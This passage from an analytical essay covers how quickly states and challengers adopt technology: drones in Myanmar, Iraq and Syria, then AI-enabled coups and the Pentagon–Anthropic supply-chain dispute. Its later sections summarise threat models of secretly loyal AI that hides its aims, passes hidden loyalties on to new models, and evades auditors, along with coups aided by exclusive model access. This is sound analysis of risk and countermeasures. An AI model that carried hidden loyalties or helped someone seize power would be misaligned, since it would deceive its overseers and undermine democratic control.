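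Such cases make existing law look more reliable than it is, because lawyers tend to choose claims they expect to win. The Midway Blitz suit also relied on existing law, without success. An older rule is most useful if it binds the agency, is specific enough for a judge to apply quickly, and concerns what officers do rather than which software they use. It also needs a plaintiff who can sue in time and an executive that obeys the court.

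When those conditions hold, an existing rule has a political advantage over a new one. Supporters of the January bill need majorities in Congress and have to get past a veto, while the agencies only have to wait. The limit on warrantless arrests is already in force, so the agencies' supporters would have to pass a law to lift it.

The agency must also be unable to remove the rule by itself. Before Mobile Fortify, DHS had department-wide limits on facial recognition and a central office that reviewed new tools for privacy problems. According to records that WIRED reviewed, DHS removed those limits and dismantled the central reviews before approving the app, and it did not need a vote in Congress for any of these steps.

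## Do armed challengers adopt new technology before armies do, and keep the lead?

Mobile Fortify spread quickly because the government already had the photographs, the officers and most of the legal authority. An armed group starts with none of these, but it doesn't need a budget line or a privacy analysis either. Small drones are the best-documented recent test of how much that freedom helps. People flew most of them by remote control, so they are evidence about how fast organizations adopt a technology, not about AI. In Myanmar, the resistance led in drone use for about three years before the army overtook it, but it has still kept most of the towns it took. In Iraq, the Islamic State's lead lasted less than a year.

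### Three years ahead in Myanmar

On February 1, 2021, Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, and over the next few months it killed more than 500 people while crushing protests. Many young protesters joined new armed groups, generally called People's Defense Forces (PDFs), which allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts the army's strength at 350,000 personnel. The army also had jets, artillery and the state's oil and gas revenue.

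The army had drones long before the resistance was first reported using them. ACLED, an organization that records political violence around the world, dates the first reported use by the resistance to December 2021, ten months after the coup. According to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), the army started using drones in 2014, began making them in 2016 and carried out its first reported drone strike in 2020. In March 2022 it flew hundreds of them at a parade.

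The army, however, made little use of cheap drones. It kept a small number of military models, mostly for reconnaissance. Arnold blames old habits and slow central procurement, and adds that the air force had little reason to look for alternatives because it had no rival in the air. The army owned drones first, but a deployment lag ends when a technology is used at a scale that matters, and the resistance was the first to use commercial drones at that scale.

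The resistance's lead was greatest during Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies began on October 27, 2023. They had spent months buying agricultural drones from Chinese shops and probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs. ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance in January 2024 and only five or six by the army, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025).

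Myanmar's army bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare that July, but it was slower to put the drones to use. Four rebel fighters told Reuters, more than three years after the coup, that they had seen only a handful of army drones at a time in recent months. By January 2025, a frontline officer told AFP, for *Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics* (2025), that the army had been "very weak in technology" but was now counterattacking with drones. The next month, the army carried out more drone strikes than the resistance for the first time. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) found a wider gap a year later.

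| Period | Strike events by the resistance | Strike events by the army | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More than 130 | 5 or 6 | ACLED, reported by DW |
| February 2025 | Fewer than 40 | Nearly 50 | ACLED, reported by DW |
| January 1 to February 25, 2026 | 12 | 40 | BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor |

The two organizations count separately, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others. ACLED also counts several strikes on one place in a day as a single event, and it classifies strikes during active fighting as battles. Su Mon Thant (2026), in *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, reports 4,704 drone events from January 2021 to October 2025, 1,688 of them in battles. Monthly strike counts therefore miss over a third of the events, and the lead in battles may have changed hands earlier or later than those counts suggest.

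About two-thirds of the swing between January 2024 and February 2025 came from the fall in resistance strikes, and the rest from the rise in army strikes. In the first years of the war, the army had bought a few jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It later put better ones in almost all its major bases. One small group in Sagaing, the region where the resistance had first used drones, told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming.

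Chinese export controls also made it harder for Myanmar's resistance to buy drones. In September 2024 the government asked Beijing to block exports of drones and parts to the resistance, and China began tightening controls that November. Agricultural drones that had cost about $3,000 in 2023 rose to around $6,250, partly because smugglers had to use longer routes and Myanmar's currency had lost value. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, told DW that the controls had slowed the resistance's purchases but not stopped them, since buyers could still find parts in Chinese technology malls.

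In the timing model, the resistance is the actor and the army's jammers and drones are the countermeasure. The army overtook the resistance 38 months after the first reported resistance drone. About 22 of those months passed before Operation 1027, and the army made a real effort only in the last 16. If it had started at once and worked at the same speed, it would have caught up in the spring of 2023, before the operation began. But it probably could not have worked that fast, because China gave much of its help only after Operation 1027 had made the army's collapse look possible.

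### The land changed hands more slowly than the lead

Resistance forces seized nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By late 2024 the army fully controlled only 21% of the country, according to a BBC study cited by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The army has recovered little of this since it took the lead in drones. ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) reports that the army had lost 101 towns since the coup and retaken 22 of them by June 2026, along with about 9% of the lost territory. Other counts of retaken towns range from 17 in May (BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns*) to about 27 by July (ACLED's *Myanmar outlook*, 2026). On any of these counts, the resistance still holds most of what it captured. ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated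 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) covers the end of 2025, and its *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) gives a figure of 39% for May 2026. The small rise may come from a difference in what the two maps include.

Drones were not the only reason for the resistance's gains. By late 2023 the army had lost many soldiers and was fighting on too many fronts, while the three ethnic armies were experienced, well armed and unusually well coordinated. They also captured artillery as they advanced and used it in the next attack. Early adoption was not enough for many PDFs, which had drones for two years before Operation 1027 but lacked the ammunition and coordination to take well-defended towns.

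The army's recovery also had several causes. It began conscripting young people in February 2024, and more than 70,000 conscripts took part in its offensives the following year. It carried out 1,134 airstrikes from January to May 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024, and BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor describes air attacks as the army's main way of retaking towns. China pressed the ethnic armies near its border to stop fighting, and the army regained three of the 22 towns in ISP-Myanmar's count through Chinese mediation, without an assault. The strongest ethnic armies had also taken most of the land they wanted by the end of 2024 and did not advance toward the center.

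Success also left the resistance with towns to govern and defend, so it could no longer just leave them when the army arrived. Arnold argues that this let the army concentrate its firepower. Drones have been less useful to the army in the countryside, where resistance fighters can still disperse.

Both sides are still adapting. In September 2026, PDF drones reached a guarded air base at Mandalay's international airport, and people with businesses there told AP that the airport had closed for two days (*Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*). The army said it had intercepted all six drones, and nobody has verified the damage. The same month, Burma News International reported that the Arakan Army, one of the groups behind Operation 1027, was bringing down army drones by electronic means (*Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*).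 The army is still advancing on the ground. In November, state media claimed that it had captured a regional resistance headquarters and ten other bases (Business Standard, *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*). ACLED expected in August that the army would keep the upper hand but not win decisively, partly because so many potential recruits are leaving the country.

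### The Islamic State's shorter lead

The Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014. Iraqi forces, helped by a US-led coalition, began to retake it in October 2016. That month an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. By January 2017 the group was relying mostly on quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, some of which dropped explosives about as powerful as a hand grenade. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) examines how the group developed its drone program. Its publisher, the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, says the group scaled up the program in a relatively short time.

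The coalition was much richer than Myanmar's army, but it too was unprepared. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in a speech reported by Defense News (2017) that ISIS had for a time had "tactical superiority in the airspace under our conventional air superiority". His forces could respond only with small arms. *More ISIS Drones Brought Down in Fight for Mosul* (2017) reports that in January 2017 Iraqi troops were still shooting at the drones with rifles and other light weapons, while the Americans had technical means that an officer declined to describe.

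Iraqi officers soon claimed that jamming had solved the problem. In March 2017, one told Rudaw, a Kurdish news organization, that his forces had recorded 52 drone flights on the second day of an operation, eight after they switched on their equipment, and none in the previous five days. Rudaw's *Iraqi army says it has put ISIS drones out of service* also quotes a general who said ISIS could no longer fly a single drone.

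That was too optimistic, or true only of one part of the city. *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017) reported that US-backed fighters had seen drones seven times in September, down from more than 60 earlier in the year. The Iraqi officer counted nearly that many flights in a single day, so the coalition's figure must leave out many flights. Both counts fell sharply, and they suggest that the group's opponents took between five months and a year to curb its use of drones.

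Jammers were only one reason. US officials credited airstrikes on the drone program in eastern Syria. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Ryan Dillon, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the group, having lost 98% of its land, was less able to obtain and operate drones. Losing territory helped end the group's technical lead, whereas the challengers in Myanmar have kept most of their territory after losing their lead.

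The Islamic State had conquered most of its territory before it had armed drones, and it lost Mosul at the height of the drone campaign. The drones killed and wounded dozens of Iraqis and delayed the advance, but its lead in drones never gained the group political control.

### Why challengers start sooner and states catch up

In *Power to the People* (2019), Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, offers an explanation for why challengers adopt new technology quickly. In much of the twentieth century, governments controlled the most important military technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and could keep them secret. Other inventions spread through open markets. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and within about fifteen years revolutionaries were using it against governments. Soviet designers developed the Kalashnikov rifle for their own army,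 and it later armed insurgents across the world.

Cronin argues that violent groups choose technology that is cheap, easy to obtain, simple to use, portable and useful for several purposes, which is rarely the most advanced. They often combine it with other new products. Commercial drones fit this description well. A group that waits until a product is on sale avoids the cost of inventing it, and its access delay is close to zero.

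Challengers can also buy the product more easily than a ministry can, because a local commander can spend a few hundred dollars without a tender, a safety review or approval from a distant headquarters. In eastern Myanmar, a 27-year-old IT engineer leads a drone unit of about 60 people. He and others like him came from the cities and learned from online tutorials and videos of the war in Ukraine. They work close to the people who fly the drones in battle, so they hear about faults soon after they appear. An army's procurement office may hear about them months later, or never if junior officers are afraid to complain.

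DW reports that the newly formed PDFs also used their drone skills to win the respect and cooperation of larger ethnic armies, which had weapons and territory but less technical knowledge. This fits adoption-capacity theory, which holds that a cheap innovation favors organizations with few established habits to change.

But the same independence makes it harder for groups to expand their drone operations. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that decentralized drone warfare encouraged invention but fragmented command, which made large operations harder to coordinate. Arnold adds that some groups became complacent and kept using methods that had worked in 2023, even after Ukraine's forces had switched to drones that jammers could not stop.

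A state can let its challengers experiment and then copy what works. Myanmar's army followed the resistance in choosing cheap drones and copied some of its designs, although ACLED notes that both sides may have taken ideas from the same foreign source. Once a government knows what to buy, its money matters more than its slow start. Su Mon Thant, ACLED's analyst, told DW that the army could order a thousand drones from China while a resistance group was trying to get two. The army also had factories, foreign instructors and a general to run the new directorate. Iraq's army had an even better supplier in the United States.

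Myanmar also shows that access to an open technology can depend on suppliers. The resistance could get drones only while Chinese companies could sell them and traders could bring them over the border. Beijing could not close that market completely, but it could double the price for only one side. A downloaded AI model is harder to take back because new copies don't have to pass through customs, but its users still need a supply of computers to run it and of any drones it might guide.

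### Syria, where the state ran out of time

Catching up in 16 months doesn't help a government that falls sooner, and Syria's fell in 11 days. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) advanced from Idlib, a northwestern province, and attacked government forces. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on December 5. They entered Damascus on December 8, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

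HTS's drone unit, the Shaheen Brigades, struck army positions and vehicles during the offensive. David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that Ukrainian intelligence had sent the rebels about 20 drone operators and 150 drones a few weeks earlier, but his sources thought this help played only a modest part in Assad's fall.

The speed of the offensive makes the government's adaptation look slower than it was. HTS had been developing drones for years, which gave the army warning, and government forces had already used explosive drones to attack the northwest earlier in 2024. The army's failure therefore probably had more to do with the army itself than with drones.

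Many of Assad's soldiers were poorly paid conscripts who saw no reason to die for the government. He announced a 50% pay rise on December 4, a week into the offensive, but units kept abandoning their positions. His foreign allies could not save him because Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and Iran could not send enough fighters in time. Drones may have helped to break the army's lines around Aleppo, but they can hardly explain the fall of Damascus, where the rebels met little resistance.

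HTS was also an unusual challenger because it had built many of the complementary assets that usually belong to a state. It had dominated Idlib for years through its own administration, which collected taxes and controlled trade with Turkey, and it had merged its fighters into a more disciplined force with a military college.

The comparison with Myanmar suggests that a technical lead matters most when the opponent is already close to collapse. Myanmar's resistance held its lead for three years against an army that kept fighting and received more Chinese help as its position got worse. Assad's army was no longer willing to fight, and no ally stepped in to save it. In the timing model, E, the time a challenger needs between first use and victory, can fall from years to days for reasons unrelated to the technology. Few outsiders expected this in Syria. The Arab League had readmitted Assad's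 government only the year before, on the assumption that he had won.

### AI in Myanmar's war

ACLED describes how Myanmar's resistance groups adapted commercial drones, and the changes it describes don't include AI guidance or target selection. The success of the army's jammers also suggests that the groups' drones relied on human pilots, because jammers work by cutting the link between drone and pilot. This is thin evidence about armed groups in general, since it covers one war and stops in mid-2025. ACLED says some of the army's drones hover, identify a target and then attack, but it doesn't specify whether software or a person identifies the target.

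If drones that steer themselves became as cheap and common as agricultural drones are now, jamming would protect bases much less, and challengers might regain a lead. Cronin's argument implies that armed groups would adopt them at about that point, and probably not while they were still expensive military equipment. Free AI models that follow the best closed ones could make this happen sooner. But an army short of soldiers would want the same drones and could order more of them.

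The best-documented use of AI in Myanmar's conflict is by the government, mostly in cities. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) describes AI-enabled cameras that work with databases of identity records and biometric data, and a Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System that the authorities use to track and arrest dissidents. The military reports detaining more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026. ACLED does not say how many of them AI helped to find, and pro-military volunteers also search social media for critics.

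The young engineers who were ahead of the army in drones have no comparable lead in surveillance because they lack the state's records. ACLED expects that if the army retakes more territory, its coercive measures will affect a larger share of the population.

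## Could AI company leaders or coup plotters get round the delay?

Most challengers have to wait for assets they can't buy, or do without them. Myanmar's resistance fighters, for example, could buy drones from a shop, but not the army's records or its power to arrest people. The head of an AI company, or a few officers with privileged access to its best model, might be able to avoid the wait. They could let the state build up such assets and then use them themselves, or they could rely on an advantage that hardly requires them.

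*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for this worry. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper is about future systems that beat the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking. With such systems, leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them, developers could build AI with hidden loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Deployment lags affect these three risks very differently.

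### AI staff loyal to one leader

Rulers depend on people who may refuse illegal orders. Forethought argues that this check would disappear if AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants and developers made those systems obey one person.

But an army would first have to buy autonomous weapons, connect them to its communications and reorganize its units around them. It would face every delay that the British police faced, on a much larger scale. The danger of a coup could still begin while most soldiers are human, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

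Office software would probably arrive sooner than robot soldiers. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With enough cheap and obedient AI labor, a head of state could have every opponent's tax returns audited and leave supporters alone. Forethought is especially concerned about AI staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

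Only people in office can order any of this. A president may be able to replace the staff of the interior ministry, which an opposition leader can't do, and has a respectable reason for wanting military systems to obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military AI to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The system then carries out some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought it.

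So this route favors incumbents. It is also fairly visible, since courts and legislators could react to tenders, budgets and resignations before the systems were in use. But Forethought fears that a war or another emergency could push an army to deploy them hastily, with few safeguards and little scrutiny.

### Letting the state do the installing

A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve the institution using it while working for someone else. Forethought considers company executives the most likely culprits, although officials, employees or foreign adversaries might also try it. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims. In 2025, however, such deception was basic and easy to discover. It also took so much technical work that Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build into a prominent model unnoticed. That could change if AI takes over most of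 a company's research, because fewer employees would be able to notice. A secretly loyal AI could also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

This plot needs as much deployment as an army openly loyal to a president would, but the plotter doesn't have to do it. The army buys the machines, trains the operators and gets the legal authority, believing that the systems are its own. In Teece's terms, the supplier can use the state's complementary assets without owning them.

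The deployment lag still delays the plotter, who must wait until the state has installed enough of the systems. But outsiders see only an ordinary government purchase, so they have no reason to respond. Time for testing helps only if the tests can find the hidden loyalty. Forethought doubts that they will if the developer's AI is much more capable than the auditors' AI, and it thinks the crucial time for prevention may come long before the army starts buying. Measures that help an army adopt AI faster would also shorten the plotter's wait.

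### Advice that nobody else has

Exclusive access to advanced AI is the way around the delay that requires the least deployment. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies were using new models internally for months before releasing them, and that no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do. A few executives or senior officials might also deny their own colleagues access, for instance by citing security.

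People who control a model can ask it for political or legal advice without a procurement process or staff training. Outsiders would see little sign of this, because a plotter would not install anything.

How useful this is depends on how long the lead lasts. If a company is six months ahead and its rivals need three more months to put an equally good system to use, its leaders have nine months of superior advice. That is plenty for officers who need a few weeks to seize a capital, but a president who needs four years to weaken the courts would lose the advantage long before finishing. Plotters who expect to lose their lead also have a reason to strike early. Forethought thinks a lead could last for many years if a government merged all advanced AI development into a single project.

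Advice is also more useful to someone who can act on it. A plan to undermine judges helps a president who has loyal prosecutors and a majority in parliament, but a company head has neither. In Forethought's scenario of an executive takeover, a head of state centralizes AI development, uses the AI to win elections and prosecute opponents selectively, and then dissolves the legislature. Exclusive access can shorten the delay for a challenger and may almost remove it for an incumbent.

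Some uses of exclusive access do require physical deployment. Forethought considers a plotter who hacks the army's AI systems, which is possible only once the army has them. Of its four scenarios for a coup with military AI, only one, in which a plotter secretly builds a private force, doesn't require the state's army to have adopted such AI first. But that scenario assumes robots that can run factories without people, which Forethought acknowledges will take significant further progress.

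### Rivals, soldiers and the state

Better advice gives little advantage if everyone else has it too. Forethought agrees that many groups with the same capabilities could keep one another in check. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. A government that distrusts one of them can ask another to examine the first company's systems. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks one could pull far ahead once AI speeds up its research. It also considers the risk of a coup serious even while there are several leading developers.

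Even with brilliant advice, plotters need people to occupy the ministries, and an AI company has no armed force. Until armies automate, plotters have to win over human soldiers or at least persuade them to stay in barracks. This has not always been hard, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. But coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to be loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

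The state can also act first by arresting executives, seizing their computers and banning their products, if it finds out in time. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could take over a functioning state, but it depends on officials understanding what the company is doing.

The US government may not have enough officials with technical expertise. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the government is falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that a fixed delay will do it more and more harm if AI progress accelerates. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Officials without technical expertise could struggle to oversee suppliers, compare their products or notice that someone had shaped a system to promote an agenda. AI companies might then evade oversight and, in the extreme case, subvert democracy.

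Slow adoption therefore delays a supplier who needs the state to install compromised machines, but it also weakens the people who might catch an executive with a secret AI adviser.

It also matters which part of the government adopts AI. Vaintrob reports that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, and warns that power within the government could shift toward whichever bodies use AI well. If the army adopts AI quickly while auditors and congressional staff don't, there are more AI systems to misuse without better oversight of them. One of her examples of useful adoption is a system that finds waste or corruption and reports it to congressional committees. In the timing model, such a system would shorten R, the time until an effective countermeasure, without giving anyone new weapons.

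Vaintrob sees risks in the government simply hurrying to adopt AI. People who control its AI systems could misuse them, and automated military systems could escalate a conflict. But if agencies wait now, they are more likely to rush later, when a crisis may tempt them to skip tests and a more concentrated market may leave them with less bargaining power. She recommends hiring technical staff, improving government data, simplifying procurement, and having teams of experts ready to join the government in an emergency.

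Agencies have reported many more uses of AI since she wrote, although many are still pilots. Her case for faster adoption also assumes that officials would use their new abilities to oversee companies, but an executive branch planning a takeover could use them against its opponents.

### Rules that bind the people at the top

Many of Forethought's countermeasures are meant to stop any one person from having too much control. Forethought recommends that developers train their models not to help with coups and write similar limits into their contracts with governments. It also recommends that military orders to AI systems pass through several officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them, so that nobody acting alone can command enough machines to seize power.

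To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, that outside auditors be able to inspect each model's internal workings and training data, and that companies secure their models against their own senior executives. To prevent exclusive access, it recommends that companies share their best systems widely. If a system is too dangerous to release to the public, they should at least share it with auditors and with both the executive and legislative branches of government.

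These measures have to be ready by the time AI can really help a coup. Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many of them on the way to power, but it expects others to last because removing them would require the consent of people with reasons to object. For example, it says a government can't unilaterally change the terms of service of AI it buys. The Trump administration tested this less than a year later.

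### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using a government version of Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not consider these limits a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

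Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon insisted on terms permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied, in effect, that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools.

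Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing about who would have the final say, and neither has pointed to a specific operation that the limits would have blocked.

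On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, saw these threats as contradictory, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a threat.

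Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access.

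Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It drew on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. The memo described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

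| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement provision that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic in March 2026 | Refusal on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, September 25 |
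| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The Pentagon could reasonably see Claude's restrictions as a security risk |

Lin noted in her preliminary injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that the case touched on "an important public debate." By August the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with deployed models through a back door. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that it could not trust the company. Lin found in her order that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

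The appeals court in Washington had signaled caution in April, when it weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September its majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but found that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Their ruling covers work for the Defense Department, not the whole government.

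The majority's concern resembles Forethought's warning about secret loyalties, because in both cases a supplier's choices during training determine what the army's systems will do later. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. But Anthropic had declared its limits openly, and the Pentagon could reject them before signing. Judge Karen Henderson relied on this difference in her dissent, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

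On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

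### Did the refusal delay the state?

A government that wants a capability has to wait only for the fastest supplier that accepts its terms. The delay from one company's refusal is therefore

time the best willing supplier needs − time the refusing supplier would have needed.

If a company that could deliver a model today refuses, the government has to wait until a rival can deliver an equally good one. That might take six months, or no time if a rival already has one ready. The government faces a long wait only if every leading company refuses, in which case it must use a weaker model or build its own.

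Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to a press report described in Lin's order. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

Replacing Claude in existing work took longer than signing a new contract. In early March the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove it, and the military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. On November 20 Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". For a while, then, the delay slowed the removal of AI, because the government's staff and contractors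 had come to rely on it.

It is much harder to show that the refusal delayed surveillance or autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon was waiting for Claude to start either one, and the Pentagon says it wasn't. The refusal most likely led the government to change suppliers, with some months of disruption.

The dispute served as an early warning, making domestic surveillance with AI a public issue before anyone had shown that the Pentagon was using Claude for it. But so far the courts have ruled only on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, not on whether it may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, a much narrower measure.

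Forethought was right that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, but this government could stop buying from the company and threaten its other business. The dispute also shows that two of Forethought's recommendations conflict. Buying AI from several developers protects an army against a secretly loyal model, but makes each developer easier to replace when it objects to a misuse. A limit on surveillance would be harder to avoid if several leading companies adopted it together, and harder still if Congress made it law for every supplier.

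The episode is mixed evidence about the state's power over AI companies. Trump's order removed Claude from much of the government almost at once, and Anthropic lost its military business. Yet by April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new top model, which had strong cybersecurity skills. Losing the military business did not break the company, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker.

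### A voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. AP reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding".

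These commitments overlap with some of Forethought's countermeasures. An external auditor could check models for secret loyalties, and a board committee could ask who has access to unreleased models. But a chief executive planning to seize power could withhold the training data an auditor needs, and the accord provides no penalty for that. Criminal law would still apply to a plot, but prosecutors would have to learn of it first.

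Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the accord. An overseer might help the executive branch detect a plot inside a company, but would offer little protection if the executive branch itself wanted to misuse the company's models. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the models and a duty to report to Congress would protect better against both threats, but only legislation can create one.

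## Would more capable AI shorten the delay equally for all sides?

Much of the delay in the cases so far came from a shortage of skilled people. British police forces were short of trained operators and auditors, and US agencies of AI specialists. AI systems that could do this work would shorten these delays, but they could not shorten a legally required notice period or supply a missing vote in Congress. More capable AI would therefore probably speed up executive agencies more than the courts and legislatures that check them.

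### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society greatly, as electricity did, but over decades. They think people confuse inventing a method with turning it into products, and confuse both with the slower process of organizations adopting those products and reorganizing around them. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

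Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, including criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are hard to test because developers can't anticipate every condition in which people will use them. For example, a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting the illness.

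These delays depend on someone penalizing the user for mistakes. Regulators oversee hospitals, and patients can sue them. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its license and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. A secret police force usually faces no comparable penalties, so this part of the argument applies to it only weakly. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

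They wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. The Mobile Fortify app now looks like a counterexample, since US immigration officers used it more than 100,000 times within a year of the first internal privacy document about it. However, the border service behind the app was already years old, and only access to it spread quickly.

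### Could AI do the installing?

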